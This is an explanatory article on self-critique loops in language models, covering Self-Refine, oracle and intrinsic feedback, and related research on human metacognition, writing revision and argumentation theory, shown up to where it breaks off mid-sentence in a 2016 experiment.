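# Self-critique and critique-and-revise in language models, with their background in metacognition and argumentation theory

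## The loop of draft, critique and revision

Self-critique is a procedure for improving a large language model's answers. A model writes a draft, the same model or another one writes a critique of what is wrong with it, and a model then rewrites the answer to fix the faults. Researchers also call the procedure self-correction or self-refinement, and they have applied it to arithmetic, computer code, summaries, translation and the removal of offensive language. Related work in two other fields is older. Psychologists study metacognition, which includes how people check their own thinking, and argumentation theorists study what an objection does to the claim it attacks.

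The case for the procedure rests on the hypothesis that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them", as Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put it in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*. The experience of proofreading makes this plausible. But in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct one at the first attempt. Part of the explanation lies in how these models produce text.

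### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

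Each factor depends on all the text before the token and none after it. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, call the process irrevocable because the model cannot revise a token once the software has drawn it, and every later token builds on it. If an answer opens with a wrong price, the model has to continue from text that contains the error.

Each new token depends on all the earlier text, so the model often has the information it needs to detect a mistake. But generation has no built-in step for going back. Unless training or an instruction makes a review likely, the model finishes the text without one. It can write later that its first answer was wrong and give another, much as people correct themselves in speech, but it cannot delete what it has already written.

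Some models, however, can revise tokens they have already generated, without a written critique. Gat and colleagues trained a model of eight billion parameters to resample recent tokens using the tokens that follow them, which helps because a token is easier to predict when the next one is known. Scores on reasoning and coding tests were 5 to 10% higher than with ordinary sampling. Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text in parallel, offer another way to revise, though their early choices can also become fixed too soon. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) describes a way of training them to replace wrong tokens while leaving right ones alone, with gains on Sudoku, mathematics and code. Left-to-right generation is still the dominant design, according to *Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

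A prompt is the text that a person or a program gives a model. The context is everything the model can draw on when it computes the next token: the prompt, any documents supplied with it, earlier turns of the conversation, and the model's own output so far. The context window is the maximum length of the context. Generation is irrevocable, but self-critique gets around this with a second prompt that contains the finished draft and a request to find its faults. Because the draft is now part of the input, the model can comment on any part of it and then write a new version from the first token.

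How well a model does this depends on its training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for example through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen set of examples.

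In reinforcement learning, another method of post-training, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, the aim is to maximise the average of $r(x,y)$ over the model's own outputs. Nobody has to write out a perfect answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running code against tests. The algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the developers intended it, so the choice of score matters a great deal when training a model to criticise or revise.

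Training of this sort also produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer and may check and correct themselves along the way. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, says this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which take up space in the context window. In the guide's example of a multi-step conversation, the software carries prompts and answers over to the next step and discards the reasoning. If a user then asks the model to review its answer, it does so without access to the reasoning that led to it.

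### The three roles

A puzzle from psychology illustrates the loop. A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The puzzle is the best-known item in the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the test to measure whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind, which here is 10 cents.

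| Role | Receives | Returns | In the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The task | A draft | The ball costs 0.10. |
| Critic | The task, the draft and a request to look for faults | A critique, with or without a score | If the ball costs 0.10, the bat costs 1.10 and the two cost 1.20 together. The total should be 1.10. |
| Reviser | The task, the draft and the critique | A new answer | The ball costs 0.05. |

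The critic needs the task as well as the draft, because it has to check the price of 0.10 against the required total to see that it is wrong. Even when a model finds a fault, it may fail to fix it. The critique in the table establishes that the draft's total is 0.10 too high, but it does not give the right price. A reviser that took the whole excess off the ball would get a ball for 0 and a bat for 1.00, which total 1.00 instead of 1.10. Each cent taken off the ball also comes off the bat, so the reviser should take only half the excess off the ball. If $b$ is the price of the ball, then $b+(b+1.00)=1.10$, so $b=0.05$.

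One model can draft, critique and revise under three different prompts, or different models can share these steps, which Kamoi and colleagues call cross-model correction. Some versions drop the written critique and ask directly for a better answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used this two-step form for logic problems and word games, and kept the separate critique for harder questions, where writing it out might expose particular gaps in the reasoning. A critic can also comment on each step of a solution before the generator goes on to the next, rather than on a complete draft.

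The revised answer can go back to the critic as a new draft, so the loop needs a rule for stopping. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two common ones: stop after a fixed number of rounds, or stop when the quality of the output no longer changes. The loop can also stop as soon as the critic finds nothing wrong, but this rule depends on the critic's accuracy. The loop ends with the wrong answer, 0.10, if the critic misses the error in the bat-and-ball draft, and it continues unnecessarily if the critic reports an error in a correct answer. Extra rounds also take more time and money. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a plain answer took one call to the model, an answer with one round of correction took three, and an answer with two rounds took five.

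### Where the feedback comes from

Two loops of draft, critique and revision can give the critic completely different information, so published results are hard to interpret without knowing which kind of feedback produced them.

In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its own draft with no new information from outside. It adds up the two prices itself and gets 1.20. In principle, the model could have produced everything in the critique when it wrote the draft. An improvement is therefore evidence that the model can benefit from a second look, which is why Stav and colleagues regard the intrinsic setting as the more direct test of a model's ability to correct itself.

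External feedback is information that the model did not produce, such as a test result, a search result or a person's comment. For the puzzle, a small program could calculate the total from the proposed price and return 1.20. Often this information can be obtained only once there is a draft, because a program has to be written before it can be run, and a search to verify a claim has to start from the claim. A gain with external feedback shows that the model can use good evidence about its mistakes, but not that it would have found them unaided. Comments from a second model are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues count them as external. Kamoi and colleagues exclude cross-model loops when they ask whether a model can improve its own answers, reasonably, since a different model may know different things.

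Oracle feedback comes from the known correct answer. If that answer is 0.05 and the draft gives 0.10, the feedback is that the draft is wrong. The experimenter usually uses this feedback to decide when to stop, so the loop revises only wrong answers. Accuracy therefore cannot fall, however poor the critic is.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the oracle signal. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, and it solved 75.9% of them at the first attempt. Up to two rounds of correction raised accuracy to 84.3% with the oracle signal, while two rounds without it lowered accuracy to 74.7%. The gap was much wider on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the oracle and fell to 41.8% without it.

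The rise on the multiple-choice questions is less impressive than it looks, because the oracle signal itself gives the model substantial information. Each question has five options, so learning that one is wrong leaves four. A program that guessed at random among the remaining options would find the right one within two tries half the time, which would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% without any ability to criticise answers. Nobody has this signal in ordinary use, since a person who knew the answer would not need to ask. In reinforcement learning, however, developers may legitimately score practice answers against known solutions, provided that the finished model works without them.

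The 2023 figures for intrinsic self-correction come from old models and should not be used to judge current ones. Stav and colleagues tested five newer models without outside feedback and found gains that depended heavily on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on logic problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

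### Self-Refine, the early standard form

The version of the loop that later work most often takes as its starting point is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. It uses a single model with no extra training. Three prompts, each with a few worked examples, turn that model into generator, critic and reviser by turns. With $M$ for the model, $x$ for the task and $y_t$ for the draft after $t$ rounds, the algorithm runs as follows:

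1. The model writes a first draft from the task: $y_0=M(p_{\text{gen}},x)$.
2. It comments on the current draft: $f_t=M(p_{\text{fb}},x,y_t)$.
3. If the comments signal that no more work is needed, or the rounds have run out, the loop returns $y_t$.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites: $y_{t+1}=M(p_{\text{ref}},x,y_0,f_0,\dots,y_t,f_t)$, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The symbols $p_{\text{gen}}$, $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ stand for the three prompts. The rewriting step receives all the drafts and comments so far, because having its previous mistakes in context makes the model less likely to repeat them. The prompt for comments instructs the model to identify specific faults and suggest fixes. For a slow program, a useful comment would identify the loop that wastes the time and suggest a replacement.

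Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks: replying in a dialogue, making code faster, making code more readable, solving school mathematics problems, rewriting a review to express the opposite sentiment, inventing acronyms, and writing sentences that use a long list of given concepts. They used GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, plus OpenAI's Codex for code. Their main result was an improvement of 5 to 40 percentage points over the same models answering once. This was a large gain in early 2023 for a method that needed only prompts, and it did much to make the loop popular.

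The headline figure, however, combines quite different measurements. Most of the tasks were scored by preference, with human judges or GPT-4 picking the better of the first and refined versions. This is reasonable for an acronym or a friendly reply, which has no correct answer. But a 30-point lead in preference means that judges chose the refined version more often, not that 30% more of the answers were right, and a judge may well choose a reply because it is longer or more detailed.

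Results were mixed on the tasks with more objective scoring. When ChatGPT wrote from lists of 20 to 30 concepts, the share of concepts included in the text rose from 44% to 67%, although Huang and colleagues later traced this gain to a first prompt that had not clearly asked for all of them. On the school mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 percentage points.

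## How people check and correct their own thinking

The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the early 1970s, according to Georghiades (2004). Flavell had earlier used "metamemory" for people's knowledge of their own memory. In 1979 he defined the broader term as "knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena".

Flavell's 1979 article distinguishes metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experiences. Metacognitive knowledge consists of beliefs about people, tasks and strategies, such as the belief that a list is easier to remember when its items are grouped. Metacognitive experiences are feelings during a task, such as the sudden sense of not having understood a paragraph. That feeling can lead the reader to reread the paragraph, but only if it comes at the right time. Flavell described children who studied a set of items until they felt sure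 they could recall them all. Older children who said they were ready usually did recall every item, while younger children usually did not.

### Monitoring and control

Most researchers now use a framework from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) that divides thinking into two levels. The object level is the mental work itself, such as memorising a French word. The meta level contains a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, such as the impression that the word is not yet memorised. Control is the flow from the meta level to the object level, which starts, continues or stops an activity.

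Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. Speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end of the line, and a person who only exercised control would likewise not know how their thinking was going. Monitoring is also of little use without control, because a reader may realise that the last page made no sense and still turn to the next one.

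In their account, a student preparing for an exam first decides how well each item needs to be learned, then studies it until they judge that they have reached that target. A student who judges too generously can follow this procedure perfectly and still fail the exam. In an experiment by Nelson and a colleague, people who were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it completely right later recalled 49% of the items. They had only one period to study each item, so the result may not hold for people who return to the material several times. They were probably overconfident because they judged each item while it was still in short-term memory, where it is easy to recall. Preliminary results suggested that people predicted their later recall better if they waited briefly before judging.

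Feelings of knowing are therefore imperfect evidence about memory. Nelson and Narens treat them as an optical engineer treats a telescope, examining what they show correctly and what they distort. One known source of distortion is fluency, the ease with which a thought comes to mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* explains that fluency often accompanies correct recall, which makes it a sensible cue. But when people reason hurriedly, they overlook relevant aspects of the problem, and their answer seems correct because it came to mind easily. This may happen with the answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

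Control can also influence monitoring. A person may spend longer on a word because it seems difficult, but may also conclude that the word is difficult because learning it took so long. Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) found evidence of both patterns, even within the same situation. People's confidence thus depends partly on observing their own behaviour, not only on a direct view of what they know.

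### Calibration and resolution

Confidence can be accurate in two senses. Calibration is how closely a person's average confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. Resolution is how much more confident they are in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions, get six right, and rate their confidence in every answer.

| | Confidence in each right answer | Confidence in each wrong answer | Average confidence | Share right |
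|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ben | 95% | 85% | 91% | 60% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. She knows that about four of her answers are wrong, but not which ones. Ben's average confidence is $(6\times95+4\times85)/10=91$ percent, but only 60 percent of his answers are right, so he is overconfident by 31 percentage points. Yet his resolution is perfect, because he is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

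A simple measure of resolution is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. There are $6\times4=24$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer here. All 24 are ties for Ana, so she scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Ben scores 1 because he rated every right answer higher than every wrong one.

Resolution matters more for deciding what to revise. If Ben rechecks every answer he rated below 90%, he will review exactly the four wrong ones. Ana has to recheck all ten or pick some at random. Calibration matters more for deciding whether to check at all, and Ben may not bother because he expects to be right 91% of the time.

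### Noticing one's own errors

People are very good at noticing some of their errors. Rabbitt (1966) measured reaction times in tasks where people answered each signal with one of four or one of ten responses. When people corrected a wrong response, the correction came 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than an equivalent correct response. The right response was probably already under way when they made the wrong one, rather than started again from the signal. The wrong responses were also 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than correct ones, which would fit with people reacting too soon. After a correction, the next correct response was slower than usual.

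The errors Rabbitt studied were slips, in which people know what to do but do something else. Someone who gives a wrong answer because of a false belief does not know the correct one, so Rabbitt's results do not apply to mistakes in reasoning.

Errors in writing are harder to notice, partly because of familiarity with the text. In one experiment, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, they proofread three kinds of text: their own, another student's essay that they had already read in an error-free version, and another student's essay that was new to them. The errors included wrong words such as "like" for "life". Students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. But they found more errors in another student's essay when they had read the error-free version first, so familiarity can also help. A repeat of the experiment with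 a two-week gap suggested that authors miss errors because they know the text extremely well, not because they wrote it.

Bartlett's 1982 work with schoolchildren suggests that children find it hard to spot an unclear "he" or "she" in their own stories because they already know which character they meant. Fifth-graders who wrote a story for a class anthology also corrected somewhat fewer of the errors in their own text than in someone else's, though they corrected many in both. Age made a larger difference. Second-graders corrected about a third of the errors that researchers had inserted in a text, while fourth- and fifth-graders corrected about three-quarters.

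Children can miss a contradiction even when they have the knowledge and ability to find it. *Realizing That You Don't Understand* reports that children as old as 12 judged many essays with obvious inconsistencies to be comprehensible. They remembered the information when asked, could draw the necessary inferences, and were generally willing to question the experimenter. But to notice the problem, they had to hold the two conflicting statements in mind together and compare them, which children in the third to sixth grades could do but did not do spontaneously.

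### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing

Research on writing also examines what people do once they have noticed a fault. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) used protocol analysis, in which writers think aloud as they work. They concluded that goals direct writing, that one process can interrupt another, and that writers may change their goals in response to what they have written. Writing Commons' *Problem-Solving Strategies for Writers* lists the three main activities in their model as planning, translating thoughts into words, and reviewing. The model also includes a "monitor" to account for how writers switch between these activities, which Hayes removed in his 2012 version.

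The 1981 version divided reviewing into evaluating the text and changing it, according to Becker, in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*. Bereiter and Scardamalia then proposed a more detailed sequence in 1983, called compare, diagnose, operate:

1. The writer compares the text with a mental version of what it was supposed to express.
2. If the two differ, the writer diagnoses what needs to change.
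3. The writer considers the options and operates on the text, which means rewriting the faulty part.

An earlier theory of behaviour, TOTE ("test, operate, test, exit"), already included comparison and action. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person tests the current state against a goal, acts to reduce any discrepancy, and tests again until none is left. Bereiter and Scardamalia added diagnosis between comparison and action. This step is needed because a writer can know that a paragraph reads badly without knowing how to fix it.

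The comparison between text and intention can go wrong if writers read the version in their heads instead of the words on the page. The text then seems to match what they meant, so they see nothing to diagnose. This would explain why authors overlook missing words and unclear pronouns that a stranger spots at once.

Bereiter and Scardamalia studied diagnosis separately by giving essays to sixth- and twelfth-graders. The students marked a problem in green if they knew exactly what it was and in red if they were unsure. They then chose from 13 cards with comments such as "Incomplete idea". The cards improved their diagnoses, which suggests that students often sense a fault before they can name it.

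Better support for checking does not guarantee a better text, however. Bereiter and Scardamalia also had elementary-school children go through all three steps on their own sentences, again with cards. Of the children, 74% thought the procedure made writing easier, but their revisions usually did not improve the text, and they could not explain why they had picked a particular card. Other research found that children can generally fix a place that might confuse a reader once they have identified it. The two findings are compatible if the children with the cards were reacting to a vague sense that something was wrong and had not identified a specific problem for the reader.

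Skilled writers sometimes repair faults they never noticed. In a 1986 experiment by Flower and colleagues, which Becker also reviews, students, teachers and professional writers turned a coach's letter about college sports into a handout for first-year students. The expert writers detected only 58% of the problems the researchers had planted in the letter, but 91% were gone from their finished versions. An expert who finds a serious problem with the whole text may stop looking for smaller ones, and one who finds a great many may decide that it is quicker to write a new text. In both cases, rewriting also removes faults the expert didn't detect.

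Rewriting also has risks, because the writer has to plan and compose new text while keeping the purpose in mind. Students in the same experiment had more trouble finding the planted problems, and they introduced many new ones as they rewrote. Becker adds that inexperienced writers tend to prefer rewriting because they assume it is easier. A count of detected errors is therefore a poor measure of the revised text's quality, since it would underrate the experts and miss the problems the students introduced.

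### Getting a better second judgement

If people miss errors because their first answer still seems right, it may help to make them think about how it could be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in a 1984 paper on considering the opposite. In one experiment, participants rated studies of the death penalty, which people tend to judge as better conducted when the results support their own view. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had pointed the other way. Asking this question reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair. Another experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result. Both experiments measured bias, though, and less biased people are not necessarily more accurate.

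In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either straight away or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports these results, recomputed from the raw data, alongside those of two later attempts to repeat the immediate version. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

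| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Reduction from first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% |
| Hourihan and Benjamin | 170 | 502 | 565 | 484 | 4% |
| Banker and McCoy, unpublished | 201 | 463 | 509 | 452 | 2% |

The second guess was worse than the first in every row, so replacing the first with the second would on average have reduced accuracy. Averaging the two improved accuracy modestly. The typical error, found by taking square roots, fell from 23.6 to 22.5 percentage points when the second guess was immediate and from 23.3 to 21.1 when it came three weeks later.

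The reason that averaging works is arithmetical. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two guesses and $t$ is the true value, then

$$\left(\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}-t\right)^2=\frac{(g_1-t)^2+(g_2-t)^2}{2}-\frac{(g_1-g_2)^2}{4}$$

The squared error of the average of two guesses equals the mean of their squared errors, minus a quarter of the squared distance between the guesses. Suppose the true value is 30. Guesses of 20 and 44 have squared errors of 100 and 196, but their average, 32, has a squared error of 4, because one guess was too low and the other too high. Guesses of 20 and 10 are both too low. Their average, 15, has a squared error of 225, which is lower than the second guess's 400 but higher than the first guess's 100.

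Averaging therefore helps most when the second guess is about as good as the first but wrong for different reasons. The formula and the figures in the table imply that Vul and Pashler's participants' first and second guesses were about 19 points apart when they answered again immediately and about 23 points apart when they answered again after three weeks. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that the delay helps because people forget their first estimate and the knowledge they used to make it.

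Steegen and colleagues also repeated the experiment. They registered their plan in advance and set a minimum of 48 participants for the delayed version and 439 for the immediate version, because the earlier results implied a small effect there. The average of two guesses was more accurate than a single guess in both versions.

Waiting three weeks is rarely practical. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed a faster method, dialectical bootstrapping, that combines averaging with considering the opposite. A person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and works out whether those reasons suggest it was too high or too low. The person then makes a new estimate on that basis and averages the two. Bownds (2009), in *How to enhance the wisdom of one*, describes a test of the method in which 101 students at the University of Basel estimated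 the dates of 40 historical events. For students who used the method, the average was 4.1% more accurate than the first estimate, and 72% of them benefited, as The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported. Students who simply gave their best estimate a second time gained 0.3%.

White and Antonakis disputed this comparison in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*. Students without the dialectical instructions often gave the same date twice, and averaging two identical dates changes nothing. Herzog and Hertwig had measured each student's median gain across the events. A student who repeated more than half of the dates would have a median gain of zero, however much the other estimates improved. The difference between the two groups disappeared with measures that did not depend on the number of repeated answers. White and Antonakis concluded that people do not need dialectical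 instructions to benefit from averaging. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) continued to defend the method, but both sides accept that averaging one person's estimates can improve accuracy.

White and Antonakis also suggest that people may sometimes repeat their first answer because they know they cannot improve on it. If so, telling them to change every answer overrides a judgement that is partly sound. The instruction may still be useful, because people do not always average their two estimates and may instead try to pick the better one. In later experiments, people who had been told to contradict themselves were more likely to combine their estimates.

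## What argumentation theory says about objections

Thinking of reasons why an answer could be wrong helps only if the reasons are good. Argumentation theory studies which part of an argument an objection attacks and whether the conclusion is still justified afterward. Philosophers and legal theorists began this work, and computer scientists later gave it a mathematical form.

### The parts of an argument

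The philosopher Stephen Toulmin wrote *The Uses of Argument* (1958) to oppose the idea that formal logic is a universal science of good reasoning. Logicians usually divide an argument into premises and a conclusion, but Toulmin distinguished six parts. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains them using Toulmin's example of Harry, a man born in Bermuda. The last column of the table applies them to the wrong draft answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle.

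| Part | Role | Harry | The draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement that needs support | Harry is a British subject. | The ball costs 0.10. |
| Data | The facts behind the claim | Harry was born in Bermuda. | The two cost 1.10 together, and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. |
| Warrant | The rule that permits the step from data to claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. | Subtracting 1.00 from the total leaves the price of the ball. |
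| Backing | The reason the rule holds | British nationality law | A total minus one of two prices leaves the other price. |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | Presumably | None: the draft states the price as certain. |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the rule does not apply | Harry's parents were aliens, or Harry has become an American. | The 1.00 is not the price of the bat. |

The draft's data and backing are both true. But the backing only supports subtracting the price of the bat, and 1.00 is the difference between the two prices, so the fault is in the warrant. A critic who checked only the facts and the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, since 1.10 minus 1.00 is 0.10. Warrants are also easy to overlook because writers often leave them unstated. To bring them out, Toulmin asks "How do you get there?"

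What counts as good backing depends on the subject. In Toulmin's examples, biological classification supports the rule that a whale will be a mammal, statutes support the rule that a Bermudan will be a Briton, and statistics support the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. A critic who does not know a field's standards may therefore ask for the wrong kind of support.

Toulmin considered mathematics a poor model for argument in general, because most arguments allow exceptions. The puzzle is a convenient example because its answer is certain, but objections to a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion are rarely so conclusive.

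### Rebutting and undercutting objections

Defeasible reasoning gives good support to a conclusion but allows exceptions, so new information can make it reasonable to withdraw the conclusion while still accepting the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea to Aristotle and describes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that special circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the standard definition of a contract is satisfied.

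In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater, which is information that can require someone to withdraw a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. Someone who has seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white, and a black swan rebuts this. An ornithologist's statement that not all swans are white also rebuts it, but less decisively, because the ornithologist could be wrong.

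An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the reasons to the conclusion. If Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is an incompetent ornithologist, Herbert's statement about swans is no longer a reason to believe what he said. The statement may still be true, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

In the puzzle, "the ball costs 0.05" rebuts the draft, because the ball cannot have two prices. "The subtraction treats the bat as costing 1.00" undercuts the draft. The critique that the total would be 1.20 is also a rebuttal, since it shows that the answer is wrong without identifying the faulty step.

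An undercutting critique identifies the faulty step but does not show whether the answer is wrong. A reviser who receives one should therefore redo that step instead of automatically changing the answer.

Conflicting answers, such as 0.05 and 0.10, rebut each other because each is equally a reason to reject the other. Pollock imagines people in a windowless room who hear from Jones that it is raining and then from Smith, who is also reliable, that it is not. Without other evidence, they should withhold belief. A second model that only returns a different answer creates the same deadlock. In the puzzle, adding the prices resolves the deadlock, because 0.05 and 1.05 make the required 1.10.

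### Critical questions and the burden of proof

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of defeasible argument. His 1996 collection contained 25, according to *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002). Each scheme comes with critical questions that test whether the pattern holds in a particular case.

The scheme for expert opinion has two premises: a source is an expert in some field, and the source asserts a statement that belongs to that field. The conclusion is that the statement is plausibly true. Walton's 1997 version has six critical questions:

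- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the source an expert in the field that the statement belongs to?
- What did the source actually say that implies the statement?
- Is the source personally trustworthy?
- Does the statement agree with what other experts say?
- Does the source's opinion rest on evidence?

Simon's remark about Herbert is a negative answer to the question about credibility, so it undercuts the argument. Evidence that other experts disagree would rebut the argument, because their opinions support the opposite conclusion.

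Critical questions also affect the burden of proof, which is the duty to support a position or give it up. An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, so the burden shifts to anyone who objects, as Godden and Walton (2007) explain. The objector can shift it back by asking one of the scheme's critical questions. The argument then loses its weight until its proponent answers the question successfully.

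Suppose a man tells his sister that a mushroom is edible because a botanist said so. She should provisionally accept his conclusion. If she asks whether the botanist knows about fungi and her brother cannot answer, she no longer has to accept it, although nobody has shown that the mushroom is poisonous.

It is less clear whether every question should have this power. In *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, Walton and Godden list the connection between critical questions and the burden of proof among the theory's unsolved problems. *Shifting the Burden of Proof in Witness Testimony* (Walton, 2014) discusses one approach, which is to classify the questions as assumptions or exceptions. The proponent has to answer a question about an assumption as soon as someone asks it, but a person who raises an exception, such as the expert's dishonesty, has to provide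 some evidence.

The distinction matters for automated critics because a model can easily produce questions about any draft. No draft would be acceptable if every unanswered question counted against it.

### Objections to objections

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, sets aside the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. The aim is to give a scientific account of the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". An abstract argumentation framework is a pair

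$$AF=(AR,\ \text{attacks}),\qquad \text{attacks}\subseteq AR\times AR$$

where $AR$ is a set of arguments and the pair $(X,Y)$ belongs to the attack relation if $X$ attacks $Y$. An argument $X$ is acceptable with respect to a set $S$ if, for every argument that attacks $X$, some member of $S$ attacks that attacker. In other words, $S$ defends $X$.

Let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments that $S$ defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which $F(S)=S$. If there are finitely many arguments, one can find this set by starting with the empty set and applying $F$ until the result stops changing. Arguments that nothing attacks enter first, followed by the arguments they defend.

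Consider four arguments about the puzzle:

- A, the draft: the ball costs 0.10, because 1.10 minus 1.00 is 0.10.
- B, a critique of A: if the ball costs 0.10, the bat costs 1.10 and the total is 1.20.
- C, a mistaken objection to B: the bat costs 1.00, so the total is 1.10, as required.
- D, a reply to C: a bat at 1.00 would cost only 0.90 more than a ball at 0.10, and the puzzle requires 1.00 more.

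Here B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. The calculation runs as follows:

$$F(\varnothing)=\{D\},\qquad F(\{D\})=\{B,D\},\qquad F(\{B,D\})=\{B,D\}$$

Nothing attacks D, so it enters at once. D defends B by attacking C. A stays out because its attacker, B, is never successfully attacked. The grounded extension is $\{B,D\}$, so the critique stands and the wrong draft falls. Without D, the result is different:

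$$F(\varnothing)=\{C\},\qquad F(\{C\})=\{A,C\},\qquad F(\{A,C\})=\{A,C\}$$

Now C has no attacker, and it defends A by attacking B. The wrong draft is accepted again even though the critique was correct. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, calls this reinstatement and gives an example. Ralph usually goes fishing on Sundays. On Mother's Day he visits his parents instead, but this year they are away on holiday, so he can go fishing after all.

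The method cannot detect that C is mistaken. It treats C as a sound argument until someone supplies D, so critiques need checking, and so do replies to them. A loop that passes every critique straight to the reviser has no place for such a reply. If the critique wrongly faults a correct draft, nothing attacks the critique, and the draft is rejected. Meta-verification adds the missing check by testing whether the faults named in a critique are real. The checking has to end somewhere, ideally in something as easy to confirm as the subtraction in D.

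If the answers "0.10" and "0.05" attack each other and there is no other argument, the grounded extension is empty, so neither answer is accepted. This matches Pollock's advice to withhold belief. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that do not attack one another and that defend all their own members. Here there are two, one for each answer, so a person could defend either answer, but the extensions do not determine which to choose.

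Adding more critics does not always settle a dispute either. In another of Caminada's examples, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says that Elmo is, and Elmo says that Bert is. None of the three arguments can be accepted or rejected.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for exchanges with other people, in which speakers need to persuade and listeners need to decide what to accept. Most theories instead treat reasoning as a way for individuals to reach better beliefs and decisions. On their account, confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, looks less like a defect, because an ability that evolved for argument should produce reasons that support a given conclusion. The article adds that people also look for such reasons when they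 merely expect to have to defend an opinion, which can allow mistaken beliefs to persist.

The theory also implies that people should be less demanding about their own arguments than about other people's. A speaker can save effort by opening with a weak argument and improving it only if the listener objects, but a listener who accepts weak arguments may end up believing something false.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by having people judge their own arguments without knowing it. They recruited 237 people in the United States online and gave them five logic problems, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer to each problem and explained their choice. They then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer, plus an answer and argument supposedly from another participant. They could then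 change their answer.

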